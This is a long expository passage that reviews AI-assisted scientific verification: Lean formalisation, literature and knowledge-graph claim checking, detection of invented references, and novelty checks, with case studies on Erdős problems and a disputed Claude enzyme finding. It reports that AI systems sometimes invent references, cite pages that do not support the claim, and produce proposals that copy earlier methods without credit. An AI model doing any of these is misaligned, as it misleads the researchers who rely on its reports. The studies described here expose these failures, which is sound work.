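Later work has moved towards finding the assumptions as well as using them. Srivastava, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI Noether*, start with a law that the known axioms cannot explain and look for an axiom that would fill the gap. Suppose the theory contains $x^2=ay^2$ and the data show that $b^2x^2=az^2$. Together these give

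$$a(z^2-b^2y^2)=0$$

so $a=0$, $z=by$ or $z=-by$. Adding any one of the three to the theory explains the law, and logic alone cannot show which is true.

When Srivastava and colleagues removed one axiom from known theories, the program recovered it in almost every case. When they removed two or three at once, it found an explanation in 37 of 100 cases. The program still works only with polynomials.

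Language models can now write the axioms, the statement and the proof in Lean, which makes it easier to prove something other than the intended physics. *FormalScience* (Meadows, Zhang and Freitas, 2026) used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, with one physicist supervising, to formalise 200 university physics problems. Lean accepts all 200 proofs, but more than three quarters of the quantum mechanics proofs replace physical objects with simpler mathematical ones, such as a single complex number for a quantum state.

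The solution to one electricity problem should integrate over space to find the energy of a charge, but the Lean version assumes the relevant formula and verifies only that $x-0=x$. Meadows and colleagues attribute much of this to Lean's mathematical library, which lacked the usual notation for quantum mechanics and vector calculus. Both models are also old by late 2026, so current ones may do better.

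Formalising can improve the physics too. In about a quarter of the 200 problems, the Lean version includes assumptions that the original left out, such as a denominator not being zero. Krippendorf and colleagues report a more consequential case, where formalisation showed that a stability condition from a widely cited 2006 paper on Higgs particles did not cover some edge cases. They find that current AI is better at proofs than at choosing definitions.

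### Reviewing only the assumptions and conclusions

*Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026) describes a system meant to reduce how much of a formal proof a person has to read. An agent receives a question in ordinary language, proposes a mathematical model, lists its assumptions and derives an answer in Lean. Once Lean accepts the proof, the system extracts the assumptions and conclusions for a researcher to review. If the researcher rejects any of them, the agent revises its work.

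Two agents, based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, worked separately on four questions.

| Question | Claude's answer | GPT's answer | Lines for review, of total (Claude; GPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten balls drawn from a box of 50 are black. How likely is the next to be black? | 81.5% | 81.5% | 23 of 363; 24 of 289 |
| How many fish live in a lake? | 5,870–5,880 on average | About 3,388 on average | 97 of 428; 39 of 207 |
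| When should a cook add salt so that water boils soonest? | Adding it at once is no slower | Adding it at once is no slower | 41 of 329; 27 of 273 |
| How long does coffee take to cool from 90 to 60 °C? | About 22 minutes | 30–32 minutes | 25 of 115; 16 of 273 |

The researcher had to read about 13% of the code. The saving is smaller than this suggests, because the eight runs needed 27 human reviews in total, and all but one needed more than one. The reviewer also has to understand Lean.

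Medvedev and colleagues count all eight answers as correct, although the agents disagree about the fish and the coffee. The coffee answers can both be right, since each agent chose its own cup and only GPT's model included the heat stored in the mug. The fish estimates are harder to reconcile. GPT's interval of 2,554 to 4,399 excludes Claude's main estimate, and they do not compare either estimate with the true number of fish in the simulated lake. Claude's narrow range is also misleading because it bounds the average under only one set of assumptions. The average falls to about 2,800 if fish are easier to detect and rises to about 17,000 if they are harder to detect.

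Even the agreement about the balls depends on a shared assumption, since both agents used a beta-binomial distribution, a common smooth choice. In the question, the share of black balls across similar boxes has a mean of 75% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Those figures also fit a mix in which about 92% of boxes contain 39 black balls and the rest contain 20 or 21, in the right proportions. Ten black draws almost rule out a box with 20 or 21, so the chance that the next ball is black is 29 in 40, or 72.5%, and Lean would accept a proof of either this answer or the agents' answer from the corresponding distribution.

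The trial shows that agents can put simple scientific arguments into this form. It doesn't show how often a reviewer would miss a bad assumption, because nobody planted any. The trial also leaves out most of the work of building theories. As Medvedev and colleagues point out, no amount of data logically implies a general theory, so a proof from data to theory needs further assumptions, such as a probability model.

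### False axioms and true anomalies

The derivation of Einstein's time dilation shows how a false axiom can lead to a valid proof of a false claim. In a light clock, light bounces between two mirrors a distance $d$ apart. When the clock is at rest, a round trip takes $t_0=2d/c$, where $c$ is the speed of light. When the clock moves sideways at speed $v$, the light follows a slanted path, and by Pythagoras it travels $\sqrt{4d^2+v^2t^2}$ in a round trip of duration $t$.

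Relativity says that the light still travels at $c$. A Newtonian would add the clock's motion to the light's and get a speed of $\sqrt{c^2+v^2}$. The two assumptions give

$$c^2t^2=4d^2+v^2t^2\;\Rightarrow\;t=\frac{t_0}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}},\qquad (c^2+v^2)t^2=4d^2+v^2t^2\;\Rightarrow\;t=t_0$$

Both derivations are valid, so a proof assistant would certify the Newtonian conclusion that moving clocks keep normal time. Cornelio, Dash and colleagues confirmed that the Newtonian axioms are consistent with each other, so checking them for contradictions would not have found the error either. At motorway speed, a clock slows by only about four parts in a quadrillion, and the atomic clocks that can measure this did not exist in Einstein's time.

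Leaving an axiom out is less dangerous, because removing an assumption never makes more claims provable. It becomes a problem when another axiom rules out the missing effect. Claude's coffee model assumes that the mug stores no heat, which makes a definite cooling time provable. The proof would fail without either that assumption or a figure for the heat the mug stores. A simulator with missing physics has the same problem, but here the assumption is written down where a reviewer can see it.

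A filter with only the same Newtonian axioms would also reject a true discovery, time dilation. AI-Descartes produced four formulas from atomic-clock measurements, all incompatible with Newtonian theory. Cornelio, Dash and colleagues treated this as evidence against the theory, since the formulas fitted relativity much better. AI-Hilbert was given both the Newtonian and relativistic versions of the axiom, had to drop one, and used the data to keep the relativistic version. In both cases, someone had already supplied the right alternative.

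Srivastava and colleagues mention a current anomaly of this kind, in which standard models of the Big Bang predict three times as much lithium as astronomers observe. A filter that treated those models as axioms would reject the observed amount. The contradiction shows that there is an error, but it could be in the measurement, its interpretation or the theory.

The weight a contradiction deserves therefore depends on how well tested the axioms are. A claimed perpetual-motion machine contradicts conservation of energy, so rejecting the claim is safe in practice. Biology has few axioms that well tested. One could derive the ZAP70 claim in two steps from the premises that T cells release interleukin-2 only after a certain signal and that this signal requires ZAP70. Lean would check those steps instantly, but the premises would still need to be tested by experiment. A T cell that released interleukin-2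 without ZAP70 would be a reason to doubt them.

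## Checking a claim against papers and databases

Someone may already have tested premises like those in the ZAP70 argument. If a laboratory has measured interleukin-2 in T cells that lack ZAP70, a program can probably find the result in minutes. This check, called cross-referencing, needs neither a laboratory nor axioms, but it can only show what other people have recorded. Those records may be wrong, and many claims have no records at all.

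### From a report to a verdict

Suppose a language model writes, "CSK directly activates SRC [1], and SRC drives the growth of several tumours [2]." CSK and SRC are enzymes that attach phosphate groups to proteins. A checker first splits the sentence into two claims, because the evidence could support one and contradict the other. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool that does this for whole manuscripts. The tool finds the sentences with citation markers, and a language model matches each citation to the words it covers. The model also flags pronouns that would be unclear once the claim stands alone, and it judges hedged claims ("may activate") less strictly.

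The next step is to find relevant passages. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, give each sentence $i$ of a source a relevance score

$$R_i=0.9\,S_i+0.1\,B_i$$

where $S_i$ measures how close the sentence is to the claim in meaning and $B_i$ how many words they share. The five sentences with the highest scores go to a small language model that compares pairs of statements. For each sentence, it estimates the probability that the sentence supports the claim ($p_i$), contradicts it ($q_i$) or does neither. The table shows made-up values for the claim about CSK.

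| Retrieved sentence | $R_i$ | Supports | Contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSK attaches a phosphate to SRC that keeps it inactive | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| CSK acts directly on SRC | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Three sentences on other subjects | 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.05 each | 0.05 each |

To combine the sentences, the program weights each probability by relevance and compares the two totals:

$$P_{\text{contradict}}=\frac{\sum_i R_i\,q_i}{\sum_i R_i\,(p_i+q_i)}=\frac{0.97}{0.34+0.97}=0.74$$

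This is above the threshold of 0.52, so the verdict is "contradict". That is correct, since CSK switches SRC off.

The formula works badly when none of the sentences is relevant to the claim. It ignores the probability that a sentence is neutral, so that one strong sentence can outweigh four irrelevant ones. But if all five are irrelevant and each has, say, a 2% chance of supporting the claim and a 1% chance of contradicting it, the support score is 0.67 and the claim passes. The two scores always add to 1, so the program can return "not enough evidence" only when both lie between 0.48 and 0.52. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues chose the threshold using claims that all had evidence for or against them. On their 2,035 test claims, half of which should have received "not enough evidence", the method scored only 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1 (macro-F1, which weights the three verdicts equally).

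Qwen3 8B, a small general-purpose language model that read the five sentences together, scored 0.79. Changing its verdict to "not enough evidence" whenever the first method disagreed lowered the score to 0.74, because most of the verdicts this weaker method overturned were correct.

In these tests the program was given the document to read, as in SciFact, the 2020 dataset of claims and abstracts that supplied some of the claims. Searching the whole literature is much harder. *Large Knowledge Model* (2026) tested retrieval on 279 claims from a later version of SciFact, retrieving 50 papers for each. An existing retriever found 34% of the known supporting papers and 47% of the known contradicting ones, while the paper's new system found 76% and 68%. Many of the "known" papers came from these two systems' results, so the true percentages are probably lower.

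### The same claim in a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between items such as genes, drugs and diseases. *Unifying biomedical knowledge in a modern multimodal graph* (Vittor, Noori and colleagues, 2026) describes OptimusKG, which has about 191,000 items and 21.8 million links. To check the claim about CSK, a program looks for a link between CSK and SRC. If the graph records that CSK inhibits SRC, the claim fails. If it records only that the two interact, a poorly designed program could count the link as support.

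When a database has no link between two items, a program can estimate from the existing links whether there should be one. A simple method counts the neighbours that the two items share. If the link between the proteins CSK and SRC were deleted, the pair would still score highly because many proteins interact with both, and the program would correctly predict a link. But the score would be the same whether CSK activates or inhibits SRC, so it would not show that the claim "CSK activates SRC" is false.

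Such scores also favour items that already have many links. *Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality* (2026) cites a test on 90 graphs in which a score based only on each item's number of links ranked a real link above a non-existent one 83% of the time, on average. That score came thirteenth of 26 methods, although it used no information about how the two items are related. It does well on the usual test because real links tend to involve well-connected items, while randomly chosen pairs mostly don't. A fairer test compares each real link with false ones between equally well-connected items.

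Some systems favor well-studied molecules by design. *MolBioKG* (2026) connects a new molecule to similar known ones, and one of its rankings multiplies similarity by $1+\log(1+n)$, where $n$ is the known molecule's number of biomedical links. With natural logarithms, a molecule with a similarity of 0.9 and two links scores 1.9, while one with a similarity of 0.6 and 1,000 links scores 4.7. This makes sense for finding a well-studied molecule, but it is a poor way to judge which known molecule is most similar to the new one.

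A graph can also contain the answer it is supposed to predict. *THBKG* (Siu, 2026) dates every link so that a test can use only what was known at the time. The task is to predict which drug targets entering mid-stage (Phase II) trials for a disease will advance to late-stage trials. Among the ten highest-ranked target–disease pairs in each therapeutic area, the relative success was 4.3 to 4.5. Companies also have commercial reasons for continuing or stopping trials, so advancement is only indirect evidence that a target affects the disease.

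### Absence of a record read as disproof

The claim about CSK comes from *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They had AI systems search the literature to check 718 claims from five expert-maintained databases and answer "support", "refute" or "uncertain". Their own system, ProClaim, stores short facts from each paper, notes whether each fact supports the claim, and searches again until a separate program judges the evidence sufficient. PaperQA2, a 2024 literature agent whose developers also used it to look for contradictions between papers, stores summaries in a similar way. All the systems in the table ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer a current model.

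| Method | Protein interactions: correct (uncertain) | Nuclear states: correct (uncertain) |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 63% (26%) | 5% (95%) |
| Five abstracts | 66% (10%) | 13% (32%) |
| PaperQA2 | 71% (11%) | 19% (33%) |
| Claude Code | 83% (4%) | 22% (65%) |
| Codex | 86% (4%) | 19% (59%) |
| ProClaim | 80% (12%) | 52% (36%) |

Each nuclear claim states that a particular nucleus has a long-lived excited state. These claims are harder than usual because Ai and colleagues removed those that a model could answer from memory. Of the 85 that remained, 77 are true and eight are false. The model that read five abstracts gave a wrong verdict on about 47 of them, so it must have "refuted" at least 39 true claims. Ai and colleagues attribute the excess of refutations across their tests to the model treating a short search that finds no support as evidence against the claim.

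Some claims that the databases label as refuted may not be false. One group counts as refuted because curators rejected the entries from an earlier release, but curators can reject an entry just because the evidence for it is weak.

### Papers that disagree

Checking a claim is often hard because the evidence conflicts. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces 3,602 questions about how two to four abstracts relate to each other, and tests eight models on them.

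| Correct answer | Example | Average recognition rate |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible | Interferon treatment is linked to low white-cell counts, and adding a second drug reduces the risk | 80.5% |
| Apparent conflict | Oxidised cholesterol particles have different effects on a protein in two types of cell | 47.8% |
| Substantive conflict | Some rat studies report that the hormone ANP stimulates renin, others that it inhibits it | 50.6% |
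| Insufficient evidence | The question is how sodium affects prolactin, but the abstracts cover only the reverse | 76.7% |

The models tended to understate disagreements. They classed 35% of the substantive conflicts as only apparent, meaning that differences between the studies could explain them. The best model, GPT-6.1 Terra, gave the right category for 79% of all questions, although it ran with reasoning switched off.

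When the models were asked to resolve a substantive conflict, their main conclusion matched the reviewers' in only 4% to 34% of cases, even after they were told the category of conflict and how to handle it. In 69% of the failures, the model did not commit to a conclusion, which Zhang and colleagues regard as a bias towards hedging. The criticism is partly fair, because they kept only conflicts in which reviewers thought one side clearly had better evidence, but they also accept that other conclusions can have some support in contentious cases. A filter is often more useful if it can label a claim "disputed" than if it has to pick a side.

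Contradictions are also hard to find in long documents. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) gave models full papers on microbes and cancer in which a human reader had found 13 contradictions. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found any of them, and they found just one. Given only the relevant passages, GPT-5 recognised 12 and Gemini 11. The paper attributes the failures on full papers to their length. But the models were also given passages already known to be relevant, which a checker working alone would have to find.

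### References to papers that do not exist

A citation can fail in three ways, and each needs a different check. The paper may not exist, it may not support the claim, or it may support the claim but be wrong.

A checker that tests whether cited papers exist can create most of the errors it reports. In January 2026, İlter posted a preprint reporting that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. After a reader's question, İlter audited the same papers again and now puts the share of fabricated references at 0.14%, or 13 of 9,012 (*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, 2026).

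The first audit read the references from PDF files, where lost spaces joined identifiers to the words after them and pieces of tables looked like citations. It flagged 939 references, but none was a fabrication, and 652 resolved to the cited work. It also extracted no citations from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 fabrications.

When so few references are fabricated, even a careful checker can produce mostly false alarms. If it caught all 13 fabrications and wrongly flagged 1% of the real references, about 90 of its 103 flags would be false alarms. The automated first pass of İlter's new audit flagged 49 references, only five of which were fabricated. The other eight fabrications looked like minor errors in real references.

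Nine of the 13 were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine details of real papers into one that doesn't exist. One cites Self-Refine, a real paper, with the correct identifier but an invented author list and an altered title, so looking up the identifier would seem to confirm the reference. Comparing author names flagged only two of the nine, and the other seven were found only when someone read the entries. İlter made the final judgements with help from Claude, and no second person checked them independently.

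Invented references still seem rare overall, but they are becoming more common at some conferences. *Testing Our Foundations* (Arnold, Camp and colleagues, 2026) describes a hand check of candidates that found three invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a large computing-education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports that nearly 300 papers from three major language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 had at least one invented reference. Half of those papers were from the most recent conference.

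### Real papers that do not support the claim

Unsupported citations are much more common in AI-written reports. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research questions on the web, then used a language model to check each cited page. For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on the right topic, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. Letting models search more by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150 reduced the share of supported claims from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

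These figures depend heavily on the scoring rules. Onweller and colleagues treat a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, and they count uncertain cases as failures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another test, in which accuracy was 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. The decline with more searching is harder to attribute to the scoring rules, because they stayed the same.

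Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced such errors through three research systems in which several agents pass information along. They compared each sampled sentence with the material its agent had received. A sentence counted as an error if it was unsupported, relied on material without a source, lacked a citation, or cited too few of its sources. Agents that summarised one document at a time made errors in about 1% to 15% of sentences, while an agent that summarised all the results of a search together made errors in 62%.

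In Nvidia's AI-Q, 85% of the errors in the final report came from the agent that assembled it, and about 31% of those were unsupported statements. The rest were citation mistakes, so a claim that fails a citation check may still be true and have a source somewhere in the system. Hirsch and colleagues' automatic labels matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences.

Checking the citations in human-written papers is also difficult because the full text of the cited work is often unavailable. Mocan and colleagues' tool could obtain the full text of 86% of references in computer science but only 35% in biomedicine. About 7% of the files it downloaded were the wrong paper. In a test on eight manuscripts, 71% of its verdicts matched a human's. In most of the disagreements, the tool's verdict was "partially supported" and the human's was "supported".

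Reading only abstracts would avoid the access problem but miss evidence that appears only in the full text. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) describes checking the abstract first, then passages from the full paper if the abstract doesn't settle the question. Finding the right passage is harder in full papers, where Mocan and colleagues' tool succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 98% in abstracts.

### Sources that support the claim and are wrong

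Between January and November 2026, someone checking the claim that 17% of citations in surveys of language models do not lead to a source could have found a real paper reporting that figure. İlter's first preprint existed and supported the claim, so the claim would have passed both earlier checks. Finding the mistake in the preprint required going back to the data.

A program can look for corrections and retractions, but these often come late. Cornelio and colleagues mention widely cited chemistry papers that reported new catalysts and were retracted because of miscalculated ingredient ratios. They also mention the claim, published in the journal Science in 2010, that some bacteria can use arsenic in place of phosphorus. Other laboratories had contradicted the claim by 2012, but Science did not retract the paper until 2025. During those 13 years, a checker that relied on retraction notices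 alone would still have accepted the paper as evidence.

Counting the sources that support a claim doesn't help to check it if they all depend on the same one. Mocan and colleagues cite Greenberg's study of a claim about muscle damage. The claim gained authority as it spread through a network of 242 papers, although no data supported it. If each independent study multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 4, five studies multiply the odds by 1,024, but five papers that repeat one study multiply them by only 4. A checker therefore has to trace each citation back to the original measurement before counting it.

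The labels used to test checkers can also rest on double-counted evidence. In one of Ai and colleagues' datasets, a claim about gene regulation counts as supported if at least five papers agree on its direction, whether or not they report separate experiments. Databases make double counting easier because several may import the same result. OptimusKG merges duplicate records into a single link and lists their sources.

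Machine-written papers add another way for a claim to support itself. One model could generate a hypothesis, another could write it up, and a checker could later count the paper as evidence. The three OpenAI manuscripts with a sign error were public for a day before the company withdrew them, and a checker that saved a copy might still be using it. Invented references cause a similar problem for a checker that reads only the sentence citing a paper and not the paper itself. İlter says it is still an open question whether later papers copy such references.

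### Familiar claims and neglected genes

A checker that requires support from the literature will reject every true claim that nobody has reported yet, and it can accept a false claim that many people believe. Similarly, *Scientific Hypothesis Generation and Validation* (Kulkarni, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2025) notes that the usual measures penalise risky hypotheses and favour small advances.

Models can choose the familiar answer even when the evidence they are given favours another. Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026), in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, created logic puzzles whose constraints could not all hold. One solution satisfied the most constraints, and another satisfied fewer but agreed better with expected biology. When the constraints were stated directly, Claude Opus 5 chose the solution that satisfied the most constraints in 96% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol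 did so in 90%. When the same constraints were written as reports from different laboratories, Opus 5 often chose the biologically expected solution instead. GPT-5.6 Sol was less sensitive to the change.

Language models can favor well-studied genes. *Survey and Improvement Strategies for Gene Prioritization with Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to rank genes that might explain a patient's disease. Genes with more entries in ClinVar, a public database of genetic variants, tended to rank higher. Some of this preference may be justified, because researchers have good reasons to study genes that cause disease. But the models also ranked genes lower when those genes appeared later in the prompt, which has nothing to do with biology.

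When a gene has been little studied, a model may invent an answer. Huang, Long and colleagues (2026) report in *SciHorizon-GENE* that this happened often in preliminary tests. Accuracy in those tests also varied markedly with how much research there was on a gene. Their benchmark therefore includes questions for which databases have no entry and the correct response is "no right answer".

### What to return when the evidence is silent

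How much silence counts against a claim depends on how likely someone would be to have reported it if it were true. Let $s$ be the chance that a search finds support for a true claim and $r$ the chance that it finds apparent support for a false one. An unsuccessful search then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

$$\frac{1-s}{1-r}$$

Vittor and colleagues had a literature agent, PaperQA3, look for evidence for a sample of the links in the OptimusKG graph and for a set of false links. It found support for 70.0% of the real links and none for 83.4% of the false ones, which gives rough values of 0.70 for $s$ and 0.166 for $r$. With these values, finding support multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 4.2, and finding none multiplies them by 0.36. A claim that had a 50% chance of being true before the search still has a 26% chance if the search finds no support. Most of the real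 links without support came from experimental data that researchers may not have discussed in papers yet.

Failing to find support for a claim is much weaker evidence against it when the gene is little studied. If a search would find support for only 5% of true claims about the gene and 1% of false ones, an unsuccessful search barely changes the odds that a claim is true, multiplying them by 0.96. A checker that applies the same penalty to every gene will reject too many true claims about little-studied genes.

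A useful checker would distinguish at least five results:

- **Supported:** independent sources report the claim.
- **Contradicted:** a source reports a result that conflicts with it under the same conditions.
- **Disputed:** sources disagree, and their methods or conditions don't explain why.
- **Nothing found:** the search finished without finding relevant evidence.
- **Not checked:** a database failed to respond, or the full text was unavailable.

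İlter's first audit went wrong partly because it treated failed lookups as evidence that papers did not exist. When a checker reports "nothing found", it should also list what it searched and when, so that a person can judge how much the lack of results means. A claim with no match should then go on to a statistical test or an experiment. The same list helps a person decide whether the finding is new, though that takes a more thorough search.

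A checker can also withhold a verdict too often. OpenScholar, another literature system in Ai and colleagues' comparison, answered "uncertain" on 58% of the protein claims and 98% of the nuclear ones. It made few errors on the nuclear claims but left nearly all of them unresolved.

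## Checking whether a finding is new

A search that finds no earlier source for a claim does not prove that the claim is new, although people often treat it as proof. A claim is new only if no source contains it, and no search covers every journal, language, thesis and private draft. Checking whether a claim is true is different, because one good source is enough to support it, while a search that finds nothing is little evidence either way.

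Whether a finding is new also depends on whose knowledge counts. The A-Lab team's "new" compounds were new to its prediction platform but may not have been new to science. A finding can be new to the model that produced it, to a database, in print or to everyone. A program that searches published papers can at best check whether the finding is new in print.

Testing hypotheses for truth raises the proportion that are rediscoveries. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 hypotheses are true. Suppose that ten of the true ones and none of the false ones are already in print, so that 1% of the batch is already known. The filter passes 18 true hypotheses and 49 false ones, and nine of those 67 (13%) are already known. If the filter passed no false hypotheses, half of those it passed would be rediscoveries.

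### The usual check

Most systems that check novelty at all (fewer than half, in the survey by Ding and colleagues) use some version of the same procedure. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, describe one that writes and screens research proposals with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an early model by now:

1. The model writes search queries about the proposal and sends them to Semantic Scholar, a free index of papers. It uses the results to write better queries, and stops at 100 papers or ten rounds.
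2. The model scores the papers for relevance and keeps the top ten.
3. It compares the proposal with each of the ten in turn, and discards the proposal if it is substantially similar to any of them.

The search in step 1 fails if the earlier work uses different words. It can also fail if the work is old or in another language, since an English query may share no terms with a German paper from 1960. No query can find unpublished work. Step 3 can fail because it compares the proposal with one paper at a time. A proposal that takes a third of its method from each of three papers may not be substantially similar to any of them.

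The first version of The AI Scientist checked whether an idea was new by running up to ten searches. Beel and colleagues (2025) tested the system in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* and found that it often classed established ideas as new, including micro-batching, which splits each batch of training examples into smaller pieces. The system's papers had a median of five references, and only five of the 34 references in total were from 2020 or later.

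### Experts who were told to look for copying

To find out how much copied work goes unnoticed, Gupta and Pruthi had 13 language technology researchers examine 50 machine-written documents: 36 new proposals on topics the researchers knew well, four proposals published as examples in an earlier study, and ten papers by The AI Scientist. Gupta and Pruthi told them to presume plagiarism and search for the source. The researchers scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matches one or two earlier papers point by point). A score of 4 meant that a significant part of the method mixed two or three earlier works without credit.

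The researchers gave 18 of the 50 documents a 4 or a 5, and only two a 1. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the supposed sources' authors, who confirmed 12 cases (24% of the 50 documents). In the other cases, the authors lowered the score or Gupta and Pruthi could not reach them.

In one confirmed case, a change of vocabulary hid a proposal's source. The proposal, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", describes a way to estimate how far to trust a language model's answer. Each part of its method corresponds to a part of a 2023 paper, but the proposal calls the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". The proposal came from a study in which experts had rated machine-written ideas as more novel than human ones. The experts missed the source, though they were scoring novelty and feasibility rather than looking for one.

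The 24% figure could be too high or too low. Presuming plagiarism may have raised scores, and in four cases the source's own authors lowered the score by two points or more, but the researchers also had limited time and probably missed some sources. More importantly, nobody checked human-written proposals in the same way. Plenty of human research recombines earlier methods, so the study can't show that machines do it more often, only that they did it here without acknowledging the source.

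The study suggests that the automated check misses most copies. The check discards about 1% of proposals, but experts confirmed that seven of 36 new proposals from the same pipeline (19%) were copies. Even if every discarded proposal was a copy, about 20% of proposals were copies before the check, and it caught roughly one in twenty of them. This estimate is rough because the experts may have used a stricter definition of copying than the model did.

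### Finding the source is the hard part

To find where checks for copied ideas fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o rewrite 480 papers, 40 on each of 12 topics, as "new" proposals, paraphrasing them to avoid detection. They then tested whether two models could recognise the copies under different conditions.

| What the model had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
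| The proposal and the usual search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal and its own memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

GPT-4o's lead in the last two rows is probably due in part to its having written the copies.

If a model recognises a copy about 89% of the time once it has the source, the middle row implies that the search found the source for roughly 58% of copies with Claude and 77% with GPT-4o. Improving only the comparison would therefore leave many copies undetected. OpenScholar, which searches 45 million papers, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, detected none of the 36 copies they were given.

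These results overstate how well the detectors would catch copying by research agents, because each copy in the test came from a single paper. Agents mix sources, which makes copying harder to spot. The test also contained only copies, so it didn't measure how often a detector wrongly rejects original work, and a program that called everything plagiarised would have scored 100%.

The catch rate matters because of what it leaves behind. If a share $a$ of ideas is already known, and a check catches a share $r$ of those and never rejects a new one, then

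$$\text{share of passes already known}=\frac{a(1-r)}{a(1-r)+(1-a)}$$

With $a=40\%$ and $r=70\%$, one in six of the ideas that pass as new is already known. At the catch rate of one in twenty, the share is about 39%, compared with 40% without any check.

### The Erdős problems that GPT-5 "solved"

In the best-known mistake about novelty, the search itself worked. In October 2025 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved Erdős Problem 339 by discovering that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. A website of Erdős's problems had listed it as open. The mathematicians Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney followed up with thousands of queries and reported finding solutions to ten problems listed as open, and partial progress on 11 others.

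Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, reported that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. The site listed a problem as "open" if Bloom knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know about. Weil deleted the post. Bubeck confirmed that all the solutions came from the literature, but maintained that finding them was still useful.

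GPT-5's search was useful and a rather good novelty check, since it found earlier work that a specialist had missed. The error was to read "open" as meaning that nobody had solved the problem, when it meant only that one person had looked for a solution and not found one. The same label was misleading in the later screening of 700 "open" Erdős conjectures, where most of the apparent successes had already been published.

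No test of correctness would have caught the mistake. A proof assistant accepts a proof from a 20-year-old paper as readily as a new one. A model can also reproduce an argument from its training data without a citation or any other sign of its source.

### The enzyme system found by Claude agents

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its model had made a discovery in the DNA of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing method, was also first noticed as an odd pattern of repeats in DNA.

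*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The team gave agents a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Over 21.5 hours, 949 agent sessions gathered about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and filed 19 reports for people to read. One agent, looking at the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find, it counted the repeats and looked for anything similar among known systems and in published papers.

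Anthropic calls the system ART. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene, and an array of repeated units of about 200 DNA letters each. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but Anthropic claimed that Claude "appears to be the first to notice" the array and the partner gene.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disagreed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), which draws on New York Times reporting, says that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and known about the repeats for more than a year, but had published none of this. The team had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished findings with it. Mestre worried that this material had gone into training later models.

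Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART. It also said that Claude was not trained on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

Mestre told CNN, "It is essentially the same finding," according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), but did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work and could not show that it had. Mestre thought it more plausible that the search had relied on much more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. In an interview carried by Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), Mestre said that Claude had received a narrow problem and a dataset that experts had prepared. Mestre would call the result AI-assisted science even if Claude had reached it independently.

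Some evidence supports this view. Anthropic's technical report, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, says that the search ran without human intervention but that afterwards "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

The evidence against simple recall comes from Anthropic itself. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report that the session transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats in the DNA sequence, and they trace this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This makes it less likely that the model was reciting someone's draft, but it doesn't address Mestre's preferred explanation, which is about how people chose and framed the problem.

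Anthropic can truthfully say that it found no published description of the array, but Mestre's team may still have noticed it first. In that case, "first to publish" would be accurate, but not "first to notice". Dated drafts could settle who saw the repeats first, but not how Claude came to flag them.

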